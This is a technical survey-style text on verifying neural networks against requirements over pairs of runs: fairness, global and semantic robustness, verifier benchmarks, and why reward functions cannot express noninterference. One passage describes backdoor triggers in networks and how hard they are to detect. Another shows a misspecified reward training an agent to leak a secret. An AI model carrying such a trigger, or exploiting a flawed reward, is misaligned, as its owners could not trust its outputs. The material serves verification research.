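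Whether a network meets demographic parity also depends on the population it is applied to. A network that approves everyone who earns at least 50,000 meets demographic parity in a town where 60% of each group earns that much, but not in a town where the shares are 60% and 30%. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) therefore checks a decision program together with a population model, a probabilistic program that generates applicants. Demographic parity is a hyperproperty of the network only once the population is fixed, because the set of input-output pairs alone does not determine whether it holds.

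Individual fairness belongs with the 2-safety requirements rather than the probabilistic ones, because two similar people who get different decisions are enough to show a violation. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) had already distinguished group fairness, which reduces to computing probabilities, from individual fairness, which requires reasoning about several runs. Boetius and Leue check a related requirement with one copy of the network for each value of the sensitive attribute. Two copies would be enough to show a violation, because if the labels are not all the same, at least two of them differ.

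Counterfactual fairness is also a 2-safety property if the causal model gives exactly one counterfactual version of each person, because checking it then means comparing the decisions for two inputs, the actual and the counterfactual.

Average-case robustness is not 2-safety, for the same reason as group fairness. A network can be easy to fool on one image and still meet the limit if it does well on enough others. Information leakage shows a similar division. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) proves that noninterference is 2-safety, but that checking whether a program leaks no more than a given amount is not k-safety for any k. According to *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, fixing the limit in advance makes the problem k-safety for two measures of leakage, but not for Shannon entropy, which is an average.

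The entry for learning algorithms also needs a qualification. Seshia's talk gives the example of requiring a training procedure to produce unbiased estimates of the true gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. Unbiased estimates are correct on average over the procedure's random choices. One estimate can be far off without violating this, so the requirement is a probabilistic hyperproperty.

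### Is 2-safety little harder to verify?

Seshia and colleagues add that 2-safety properties are "in theory" not much harder to verify or test than ordinary safety properties. The reason is self-composition, which here means checking a doubled network.

Worst-case complexity results support the statement. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies networks of ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, checking noninterference, monotonicity or a simple form of counterfactual fairness is co-NP-complete, as is the standard problem of checking that inputs in one region always give outputs in another. A counterexample to any of these requirements is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

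The checks can take very different amounts of time even though they share a class. Each ReLU node is either on or off, so a network with 20 of them has up to 2²⁰, or about a million, on-off patterns, and two copies together have up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Good tools avoid going through every pattern, but doubling a network can still make an easy check infeasible. Boetius and Leue report that researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of 2017, though later methods succeeded on some networks.

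Wurm also argues that exact noninterference is too strict for trained networks. If the secret is correlated with anything in the training data, the output will usually depend on it slightly. He prefers to require that the output not depend "appreciably" on the secret, and places his version one quantifier alternation higher. A simple tolerance avoids the extra alternation, because the requirement |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for all x and x′ with the same public part, has only "for all" quantifiers. It remains in co-NP for ReLU networks.

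Some questions about networks do need an alternation. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that makes a network output a chosen label j whatever the rest of the image shows. A network has no such trigger if

∀τ. ∃x. f(x with patch τ) ≠ j.

The requirement needs a witness x for each patch, so it is not a 2-safety property. Wurm proves that if the patch's pixels can take only finitely many values, detecting a trigger is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above checking robustness.

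### Semantic robustness and rendering

Most work on robustness measures changes in pixels. In his talk, Seshia asks whether such changes can occur in the real environment, what to make of large pixel changes that leave the meaning the same, and how an error affects the system that contains the network.

To address these questions, Seshia and colleagues describe the scene before describing the image. A scene s might contain a red car 20 metres ahead, a dry road and the sun at a certain height. A rendering function R turns the scene into an image R(s), as a graphics program does. Semantic robustness requires similar outputs for similar scenes:

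∀s. ∀s′. s ≈ₛ s′ → f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)),

where ≈ₛ is similarity between scenes. If the sun moves slightly, thousands of pixels may change, but the two scenes remain close. Random noise that no scene would produce does not count, however small it is. With R fixed, the requirement is 2-safety, because two similar scenes with dissimilar outputs break it.

A scene description can also supply the missing labels. If s contains a car 20 metres ahead, the correct label for R(s) is "car", and one wrong output is enough to show an error. The specifier still has no general definition of what a car looks like, but does not need one for images that come from known scenes.

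A benchmark by Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses this idea with a learned renderer. One network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the original distance for a small range of inputs. This is a trace property of the combined network because the input includes the correct distance.

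The guarantee covers only what the renderer R can produce. If R never generates rain, a proof doesn't establish how the network behaves in rain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges this limitation for learned generators, but points out that failures can still be informative. A person can examine a counterexample to see whether the tested network made a mistake or the generator produced an unrealistic image. If the image is unrealistic, developers can train the generator on more data of that kind.

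Someone also has to choose the features. According to *SeFaR* (2026), users in earlier work on semantic robustness had to define a single feature, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. *SeFaR* uses a structured collection of features that an expert defines and a foundation model can extend during testing.

### Yes-or-no requirements and numerical ones

In a 2021 talk, Seshia classifies requirements along four dimensions. Three were already in the survey: whether a requirement concerns the system or a component, whether it is a trace property or a hyperproperty, and what its purpose is. The fourth is whether it is Boolean, meaning a system either meets it or fails, or quantitative, meaning the system is assigned a number.

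Boolean requirements are easier to combine and suit existing verification tools, while quantitative ones are more flexible and suit machine learning, which works by optimisation. Seshia recommends formalisms that offer both, such as signal temporal logic. In the braking example, one can define the margin as the smallest value of dist(car, obstacle) − Δ while the car is moving. If Δ is 2 metres and the closest the moving car gets to the obstacle is 5 metres, the margin is 3 metres. A negative margin means a violation, so one can search for dangerous situations by looking for ones that reduce the margin.

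The quantitative dimension applies to both single runs and sets of runs. In the cart-pole problem, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the pole is upright. The total reward can be measured for one run or averaged over all runs. As with mean response time, the average can meet a requirement that some single runs fail.

### How later work used the classification

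Boetius and Leue cite the survey for the observation that monotonicity and global robustness are hyperproperties, and use that observation as the basis for a general format for such requirements. Athavale and colleagues cite it for the narrower claim that global robustness is a 2-safety property. Both groups use self-composition to reduce the requirements to ones that existing network verifiers can check.

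VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving problems to these verifiers, was slower to change. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that a VNN-LIB query could refer to only one network, and that users needed special tooling to state hyperproperties. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) lets a query refer to several networks and apply a network several times, so users can now write requirements on pairs of inputs directly.

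*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Seshia co-authored, also cites the survey for its claim about hyperproperties and reward functions. But the survey does not examine what reward functions can express. It mentions only that reinforcement learning has traditionally used numerical objectives and that many researchers have used temporal logic instead, so the claim needs a separate argument.

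## Verifying trained neural networks on pairs of inputs

To check a 2-safety requirement on a network, a verifier uses two copies of it with the same weights but separate inputs. One constraint relates the two inputs, and another describes a violation in the two outputs. The verifier looks for a pair of inputs that satisfies both constraints. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network meets the requirement.

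### A score that falls as income rises

Suppose a bank's network computes a credit score from one input x, the applicant's income in tens of thousands, where x is between 0 and 4:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5 · ReLU(x − 2).

An applicant who earns 20,000 gets the score f(2) = 2, and one who earns 40,000 gets f(4) = 4 − 3 = 1. This pair breaks the bank's rule that a higher income must never lower the score. Neither score looks wrong alone, because nobody has said what the right score is for either income.

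To find such pairs, the verifier searches for x and x′ with

0 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 4 and f(x) > f(x′).

For these incomes ReLU(x) is simply x, so the only question for each copy is whether the node ReLU(x − 2) is on. That leaves three cases:

| Incomes | f(x′) − f(x) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both at most 2 | x′ − x | None |
| x at most 2, x′ at least 2 | 3 − 0.5x′ − x | Some pairs, such as x = 2 and x′ = 4 |
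| Both at least 2 | −0.5(x′ − x) | Every pair with x < x′ |

The network is linear within each case, so a solver for linear constraints can check each case quickly. If the bank changes the weight from 1.5 to 0.5, the difference is not negative in any of the three cases. The verifier therefore finds no violating pair, which proves the requirement for every income up to 40,000.

### Turning a pair into one input

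Many network verifiers accept only one network and one condition on its output. Boetius and Leue fit requirements on pairs of inputs into this format by adding two small helper networks, which they build by hand instead of training.

For the credit score, the first helper takes any two numbers between 0 and 4 and passes the smaller to one copy of f and the larger to the other. It can do this with ReLU nodes, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The second helper computes f(x′) − f(x). The helpers and the two copies form one large network, and f meets the bank's requirement exactly when this network's output is never negative. For the numbers 2 and 4 the output is −1, so a verifier that finds this input has found the violating pair.

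For global robustness, the first helper takes an input and a small shift, adds them, and clips the result to the allowed range. Boetius and Leue proved that the translation is exact for every requirement written in their format, but left experiments to later work. They suggested using α,β-CROWN, a verifier that can already handle networks with this kind of structure.

### Why only constant classifiers are globally robust

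As the loan cutoff at 50,000 showed, if small steps connect all the inputs, a network that gives any two close inputs the same label must give every input the same label. Using a smaller distance to define "close" doesn't avoid this. In the credit example, an approved income and a refused one are at most 40 steps of 0.1 apart, or 4,000 steps of 0.001, and the decision has to change at one of those steps. The same is true of any connected input space, such as the space of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

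Individual fairness has the same problem if it tolerates small differences in non-sensitive attributes. A woman who earns 20,000 must get the same decision as a man who earns 21,000, who must get the same decision as a woman who earns 22,000, and so on up the income scale. If the definition compares only people whose non-sensitive attributes are equal, no such chain can form, and a network can be fair without giving everyone the same decision.

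### What the repaired requirements guarantee

Researchers have repaired the requirement in several ways, each of which gives up part of the guarantee.

| Repair | What the guarantee says about two close inputs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance on scores | Their scores differ by at most a fixed amount | The label can still change, and the score can drift far over many steps |
| One-sided confidence threshold | They get the same label if the network is confident about either one | Pairs where the network is confident about neither |
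| Two-sided confidence threshold | They get the same label if the network is confident about both | A small change can turn a confident answer into a different, less confident one |
| Option to abstain | They get the same label unless the network abstains on at least one | How often the network abstains |
| Restricted region | They get the same label if both are in the region | Everything outside the region |

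Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, introduced the two-sided threshold because the one-sided version rejects networks that they consider safe. They describe a network that labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a change of a few pixels, "cat" with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the one-sided requirement but not the two-sided one. The two-sided requirement is weaker, but it is enough if the system discards every answer below 80% or sends it to a person. If the system acts on every answer, an attacker can still change what it does. Even if the system discards low-confidence answers, an attacker may be able to make it reject an image it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

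Letting a network abstain works much like a two-sided threshold. Boetius and Leue point out that the network can then abstain on inputs that are only noise. But a network that abstains on every input also passes verification, so the owner needs a separate limit on abstentions.

A network computes its own confidence, which depends on the scale of its scores. If a network has two labels whose scores differ by 3, the usual formula (softmax) gives a confidence of about 95%. Dividing all the scores by 10 changes no label but lowers this confidence to about 57%. A network can therefore pass a test with a 90% threshold because its confidence never reaches 90%. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this risk and looked for inputs above the threshold. They found some for every benchmark except an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

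A restricted region works only if it contains no boundary between labels, or if gaps separate the parts with different labels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that there is generally no formal description of which images are meaningful, so their guarantee covers every image, including pure noise, instead of only the meaningful ones.

### The first results with confidence thresholds

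In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built the two-copy check into Marabou, a verifier that searches for values satisfying linear and piecewise-linear constraints. Each node in each copy has two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Marabou cannot express "the labels differ" directly, so their method runs a separate query for each label. It also replaces the curve needed to compute confidence with 35 straight segments.

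The approximation is good for networks with two labels but worsens as the number of labels grows. With five labels, the error bound is about 0.34. To prove robustness above 90% confidence, the method then has to show that the approximate network has no violations above about 56% confidence, and it may find violations that the real network does not have.

They tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four public datasets. A network trained on German credit data had violations at confidence thresholds below 0.7, but they proved it robust above 0.75. For networks trained on the other three datasets, they proved robustness above 0.5 in less than a minute. One of these, trained on the Adult census data, predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its robustness is weaker evidence than it seems, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn no more than that amount. A network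 that gave everyone the same answer would be perfectly robust and almost as accurate as this one, which had an accuracy of 77%.

They also checked fairness. They proved that the German credit network treated applicants of different genders or ages alike whenever its confidence was above 0.5, and each proof took about ten seconds. A network trained on COMPAS data, which concern the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, did worse. For gender, they found violations at every confidence level. For ethnicity, they took 26 seconds to find a violation at a threshold of 0.99 and 171 minutes to prove that there were none above 0.999. That proof covers only defendants about whom the network is more than 99.9% confident, and there may be few or no such defendants.

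Other fairness verifiers, including *CertiFair* and Fairify, divide the input space by categorical attributes and compare people only within each part. FairQuant, a tool from 2025, reports the share of the input space it has proved fair, so an incomplete run still gives useful information. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead builds certified fairness into training, because checking individual fairness over the whole input space is hard. None of these proofs establishes whether a decision process is fair in a broader sense. Boetius and Leue note that a developer can meet one such requirement simply by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, even though other attributes may reveal it.

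Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead look for the lowest confidence above which a network is robust. They measure confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Their tool, VHAGaR, uses a 0-or-1 variable to represent whether each ReLU node is on or off. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, and using two copies of the network, one for each input, doubles the exponent. VHAGaR removes some of the variables by finding nodes that must behave alike in both copies. For example, if the only change is a blackened pixel, any first-layer node that does not use that pixel has the same value in both copies.

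VHAGaR narrows the range that contains the threshold, proving robustness above an upper limit and finding a violation below a lower one. With three hours per problem, the average distance between the limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. In one test on handwritten digits, the goal was to find when a black 3 × 3 square in the middle of the image could turn a "2" into a "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold, while methods that tested samples of images gave one only a third as high. An owner who relied on those methods would have trusted answers that the square could change.

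### Why two copies loosen the bounds

Bound propagation is faster. It works layer by layer, computing for each node a range that is certain to contain all its possible values. These ranges are often too wide. In the credit example, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 4 and ReLU(x − 2) is between 0 and 2, so the calculation puts f between 0 − 3 = −3 and 4 − 0 = 4. The true range is 0 to 2. The calculated range is wider because it includes combinations that no income can produce, such as ReLU(x) being 0 while ReLU(x − 2) is 2.

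With two copies, the errors add up. If we know only that each score is between −3 and 4, the difference between them could be anything from −7 to 7. We get this same range even when the incomes are at most 0.1 apart and the true difference is therefore at most 0.1, because the calculation doesn't keep track of how close the inputs were.

The remedy is to also compute a range for the difference at each node. A ReLU never makes a difference larger. If the incomes differ by at most 0.1, each node's outputs also differ by at most 0.1, and the scores differ by at most 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. This proves, for instance, that a difference of 0.1 in income never changes the score by more than 0.3.

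*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes RaVeN, a verifier that uses linear bounds instead of plain ranges. If d is the difference between the incomes, the difference between the two copies of ReLU(x − 2) is between (d − 0.1)/2 and (d + 0.1)/2, and the difference between the copies of ReLU(x) is exactly d. The difference between the scores is therefore between 0.25d − 0.075 and 0.25d + 0.075. Its size is at most 0.1, which is the exact limit in this example.

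TwoSafe, the tool in the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues, also tracks the difference, and describes the pair of inputs in a way that keeps them close from the start. For incomes between 0 and 4 that differ by at most 0.1, it would use

x = 2 + 1.95p + 0.05q and x′ = 2 + 1.95p + 0.05q′,

where p, q and q′ can each be anything from −1 to 1. The shared number p places the pair on the income scale, while q and q′ move the two incomes separately. Their difference is 0.05(q − q′), so it is never more than 0.1.

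This description also keeps a verifier from missing pairs when it divides the problem into smaller ones. Checking only pairs with both incomes below 2 and pairs with both above 2 would miss the pair 1.95 and 2.05. TwoSafe divides the range of p instead. The half with p ≤ 0 contains incomes up to 2.05 and the half with p ≥ 0 contains incomes from 1.95 up, so both halves contain that pair.

### Reading an "unknown" result

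Verifiers look for a violation of the requirement. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, UNSAT therefore means that no violation exists and the requirement is proved, while SAT comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means that the verifier has neither proved the requirement nor found a counterexample.

A verifier may fail to reach an answer because it runs out of time or memory, or because its bounds are too loose. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that complete verifiers can in principle settle every question but may need exponential time, while incomplete ones are faster but fail on deep networks because they lose precision.

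Suppose the bank requires that a difference of up to 0.1 in income change the score by at most 0.2. The network meets this requirement, but a verifier that tracks only ranges computes a limit of 0.25 and returns "unknown". It can then split the problem into the case where the first income is at least as high as the second and the case where it is lower. In the first case, the difference at each node is between 0 and 0.1, so the difference between the scores is between −0.15 and 0.1. By symmetry, the difference between the scores in the second case is between −0.1 and 0.15. The scores differ by less than 0.2 in both cases, so one split proves the requirement.

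*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduces SABRE, a method that builds on RaVeN and makes splits of this kind at nodes throughout a network. The benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by splitting | Unsolved |
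|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

Splitting raised the number of solved problems from 115 to 319 out of 817, but the other 498 remained unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. SABRE's kind of split is not always the best. On CIFAR, SABRE solved 23 of the problems that RaVeN could not, while two methods that split on whether a single node is on or off solved 28 and 31.

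A loose calculation can also produce a pair of inputs that appears to violate the requirement but does not. Running the network on both inputs and checking the outputs against the requirement exposes the error. On one ACAS Xu problem, the method from 2024 reported a violation after five seconds, but TwoSafe proved, after almost two hours and 168,798 splits, that no violation exists.

After an "unknown" result, the owner can allow more time, split further or try a tighter method. Using a smaller allowed difference between inputs or raising the confidence threshold may also lead to a proof, but of a weaker guarantee. An attack that searches directly for violating pairs is also worth trying, because a single real pair disproves the property.

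### The largest networks and the distance to language models

TwoSafe's largest network recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings and has 500 ReLU nodes. The proofs cover the full normalised range of all 561 inputs. For changes of up to 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe proved the two-sided requirement at 90% confidence in 11 seconds, but timed out on the one-sided version. At 60% confidence it found a real violation of the two-sided requirement. The network's developers had trained it with a method that favours small weights, which makes verification easier.

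SABRE handles networks with more neurons, up to 9,518, but its image problems cover much less of the input space. Both images in a pair must be within 12/256 of a chosen image at every pixel, and in many problems the limit is smaller. A proof applies only to pairs within the limit.

Developers can verify much larger networks if they build the requirement into the design. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Apart from rounding errors, the outputs for any two images are therefore at most as far apart as the images. This 2-safety requirement holds for all pairs, so no search is needed. It also guarantees that small enough changes to an image won't change its label. For example, if a network picks one label when its score is positive and the other when it is negative,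 any change to the image smaller than the size of the score leaves the label the same.

The restriction lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two-billion-parameter network trained for small changes labelled 57.0% of the test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, the label was both correct and provably unaffected by changes of total size 36/255, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255. A version trained for changes about seven times as large labelled 41.0% correctly, with guarantees for 22.4%. The best ordinary ImageNet classifiers label around 90% correctly, but without such guarantees.

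The search methods are far from able to verify language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Its feed-forward layers alone contain about 4.7 million nodes, roughly 9,400 times as many as TwoSafe's largest network and 500 times as many as SABRE's, and the model uses all of them for every token. It also has attention layers, which these verifiers were not designed to handle. Hu and colleagues note that there is no simple limit on how much these layers can increase distances.

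Besides size, another obstacle is defining which prompts are close. If two prompts count as close when they differ in one word, a chain of one-word changes connects any two prompts of the same length. A model required to give the same answer to both prompts in every close pair would then have to give the same answer to all prompts of that length.

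## Why a reward function cannot express noninterference

A verifier can find that a trained network breaks a 2-safety requirement, but then someone has to train a better network. In reinforcement learning, an owner who wants noninterference might try to write it into the reward function. For the bit service, the reward would have to rank both safe services, "always 0" and "always 1", above both leaky ones, "copy" and "negation", which no reward function can do.

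### The scores of the four services

Let f(h, y) be any score for a single run, and let q be the probability that the secret h is 1. The services then have these expected scores:

| Service | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | (1 − q) f(0, 0) + q f(1, 0) |
| Always 1 | (1 − q) f(0, 1) + q f(1, 1) |
| Copy | (1 − q) f(0, 0) + q f(1, 1) |
| Negation | (1 − q) f(0, 1) + q f(1, 0) |

The first two rows contain the same four terms as the last two. The safe services therefore have the same total score as the leaky ones, whatever f and q are. If both safe services scored higher than both leaky ones, their total would be higher too, which is impossible.

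Suppose h is 1 in a quarter of all runs, and a developer tries to discourage "copy" by giving its two traces the lowest scores. The developer sets f(0, 0) = 4, f(1, 1) = 0, f(0, 1) = 8 and f(1, 0) = 12. "Copy" then has an expected score of 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3, and each safe service has 6. But "negation" has 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 12 = 9, so an agent trained on these scores learns to output the opposite of the secret. As long as the expected scores of the two safe services add up to 12, lowering the expected score of "copy" raises that of "negation" by the same amount.

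### Scoring the whole history

Reward functions usually score one step at a time, but scoring the whole run would not help. In the bit service, (h, y) is already the whole run, and f can be any function of it.

The same problem arises with longer runs. Suppose the service receives h once and then outputs a bit at each of 100 steps. Let A and B be two ways of choosing the 100 bits that an observer can tell apart. The two services that use the same method for both values of h are safe, while the two that use a different method for each value leak. Each run combines one value of h with either A or B, so the expected scores of the safe services and the leaky ones again contain the same four terms. This holds even if the score is an arbitrary function of the complete record, because the record of a run with h = 0 doesn't show what the service would have done with h = 1. A score that compared two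 runs with different secrets could detect the leak, but it would not be a reward function in the usual sense.

### The XOR task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a task with the same structure. An agent has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the two policies that choose a different action in each state. They compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If the states are the two values of the secret, the acceptable policies are "copy" and "negation", so the task is the exact opposite of noninterference. The equal totals mean that no reward function can express either task. Another of their examples, closer to noninterference, lets an agent on a grid go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

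Their proofs also suggest a second argument. Changing "always 1" into "always 0" one answer at a time means passing through "copy" or "negation". By a standard theorem, one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. If "always 0" is the best service and "always 1" is not, one of the leaky services must therefore score higher than "always 1". If the two safe services tie for best, then both answers are optimal for each secret, and the leaky services tie with them. The theorem also covers environments where the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Abel and colleagues report that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the XOR task expressible.

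They turned this idea into an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It lists the acceptable policies and their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. For noninterference, the fringe consists of the two leaky services, "copy" and "negation". If each safe service has return v, the returns of the leaky ones add up to 2v, so they cannot both be below v. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

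Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward functions could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. The two safe services are very different in this sense, because they give different answers for every secret.

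Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, in which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. An owner who objects only to "copy" could then use the developer's scores above, since "copy" scores 3 and the other three services score 6, 6 and 9. The looser standard does not help with noninterference, because the argument from equal totals does not depend on the safe services having equal scores.

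In another of their examples, which is easier to dismiss, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions over outcomes that they produce, and these two policies produce the same distribution. The four services produce four different distributions, so the problem with noninterference remains under this interpretation.

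### Policies as points in a square

A service may also choose its output at random. Let p₀ be the probability that it outputs 1 when h is 0, and p₁ the probability when h is 1. Each policy is a point (p₀, p₁) in the unit square. "Always 0" is the corner (0, 0), "always 1" is (1, 1), "copy" is (0, 1) and "negation" is (1, 0). The safe policies are those with p₀ = p₁, which form the diagonal from "always 0" to "always 1". They include policies that ignore h and choose the output by tossing a coin.

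The expected score is linear in the two probabilities:

J(p₀, p₁) = c + a p₀ + b p₁,

where c is the score of "always 0", a = (1 − q)(f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)) and b = q(f(1, 1) − f(1, 0)). If neither a nor b is zero, the only maximum is at a corner. If one of them is zero, the maximisers form an edge, and if both are, all policies tie and the maximisers fill the whole square. They never form the diagonal.

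With the developer's scores, J = 6 + 3p₀ − 3p₁. Every safe policy lies on the diagonal p₀ = p₁ and scores exactly 6. Policies with p₀ > p₁ score more, so training moves the agent towards "negation".

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward function exactly when one can describe it by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. For the bit service, the list for each secret can be "only 0", "only 1" or "either", which gives nine possible sets: four corners, four edges and the whole square. The diagonal is not one of them because it makes the permitted answer for one secret depend on the answer for the other.

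For the same reason, no reward function can make a random choice the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. In the square, an interior point can be a maximiser only if every other point is too.

### Mixing two leaky services

The centre of the square is halfway between the safe corners and halfway between the leaky ones. The owner can reach it from the leaky corners by tossing a hidden coin before each run and using "copy" for heads and "negation" for tails. An observer then learns nothing from y, because both outputs are equally likely for each secret. A one-time pad encrypts a bit in the same way. Mixing two services that reveal everything can therefore produce one that reveals nothing. An expected score cannot reflect this, because the score of a mixture is always the average of the scores of its parts.

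The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from 1944, describes when expected scores can represent preferences between lotteries. One of its conditions, the independence axiom, is that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Suppose the owner prefers each safe service to each leaky one. Since the owner prefers "always 0" to "copy", they must prefer an equal mixture of "always 0" and "always 1" to an equal mixture of "copy" and "always 1". Since they prefer "always 1" to "negation", they must also prefer that second mixture to an equal mixture of "copy" and "negation". But the first and last mixtures are the same point, the centre of the square, so the owner would have to prefer that point to itself, which is impossible.

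Subramani and colleagues point out that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory lotteries that no whole-run score can express must violate independence or another axiom, continuity. They ask whether expressing such rankings has much benefit. For secrets, there is a good reason to give up independence. The axiom makes sense if an outcome's value doesn't depend on which lottery produced it, but a trace's value does depend on which service produced it. For example, the trace (0, 0) is a leak in "copy" but harmless in "always 0".

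### When producing a safe policy is enough

A reward function can produce a safe policy without expressing the requirement. For example, if the owner deducts one point for every output of 1, the only optimal policy is "always 0", which is safe. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function.

This is enough if the owner can specify a safe policy that also does the job, and if training finds that policy. The bit service has no other job, so "always 0" works. With public inputs, the owner would have to prescribe every output in advance, as with a trace property, but finding those outputs is often the purpose of training.

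Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy, and a policy that leaks the secret can score higher than a safe one. With the one-point deduction, the expected scores are 0 for "always 0", −q for "copy", −(1 − q) for "negation" and −1 for "always 1", so the safe service "always 1" scores lowest. If the secret is 1 in only one run in a hundred, "copy" scores −0.01, very close to the maximum, although it reveals the secret every time. Now suppose both secrets are equally likely. A policy that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 regardless of h leaks nothing and scores −0.3. A policy that outputs 1 with probability 0.2 when h is 1, and never when h is 0, scores higher, at −0.1, although any observer who sees it output 1 knows the secret.

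Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies because finding the best possible policy is not always feasible. It usually isn't in robotics, for example, so the reward has to rank mediocre policies correctly too. A developer can still train with a simpler reward and verify the result, but then the verifier enforces noninterference rather than the reward.

### Hyperproperties that a reward can express

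A reward function can express some hyperproperties. One is the requirement that the expected return in a fixed environment be at least c. Suppose the bit service earns 1 for each output of 1, both secrets are equally likely and c is 1/2. "Copy", "negation" and "always 1" meet this requirement, but "always 0" does not. Yet both traces of "always 0" also occur in services that meet it, (0, 0) in "copy" and (1, 0) in "negation". "Always 0" therefore satisfies every trace property that both "copy" and "negation" satisfy, so the requirement is a hyperproperty that no trace property can express.

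In the square, such a threshold keeps the policies on one side of a straight line. More generally, a reward function with a threshold can express a requirement that amounts to a single linear inequality in the probabilities of the runs. A limit on mean response time has this form, and so does the 80% rule for the bank with 20 equally likely applicants, ten from each group. If the network receives a reward of 1 for approving a minority applicant and −0.8 for approving a majority applicant, it meets the rule exactly when its expected return is at least 0. A network that approves four minority and seven majority applicants has an expected return of (4 − 5.6)/20 = −0.08 and fails. This reward is suitable only as a test, because a network trained to maximise it would approve every minority applicant and refuse every majority applicant.

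Noninterference for the bit service requires p₀ = p₁. With the developer's scores, a policy is safe exactly when its expected score is 6. A developer who can require the expected score to be both at least 6 and at most 6 can therefore state the requirement with a single reward function, but an agent that only maximises the score has no reason to stay within the upper limit. The scores also have to be chosen to fit the probability that h is 1. If h were 1 in half of the runs instead of a quarter, the same f would give "always 0" a score of 8 and "always 1" a score of 4, although both policies are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was thus right to include "typically" in its claim that reward functions cannot express hyperproperties.

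### Other reasons why a reward can fail

Reward functions also fail to express some requirements on single runs, and those failures have different remedies.

One cause is too little memory. Abel and colleagues considered only rewards that depend on the current step and left history-dependent rewards to later work. Subramani and colleagues adapted the XOR task to an environment in which every run alternates between the two states. An ordinary reward function still cannot express the task, but a reward machine can, because it has a finite memory of the run so far and can change its reward function accordingly. Here it stores the last action and gives a reward of 1 if the next one is different.

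A similar machine works for a bit service that receives the secrets 0 and 1 in turn within each run. The machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the output matches the previous one. "Always 0" and "always 1" get this reward at every step after the first, while "copy" and "negation" never get it. The repair works because one run now includes the service's outputs for both secrets. But a safe service that ignores the secret and tosses a coin gets only half as much reward on average. And a service with memory can repeat the first secret it receives forever, which gets the full reward and reveals that secret.

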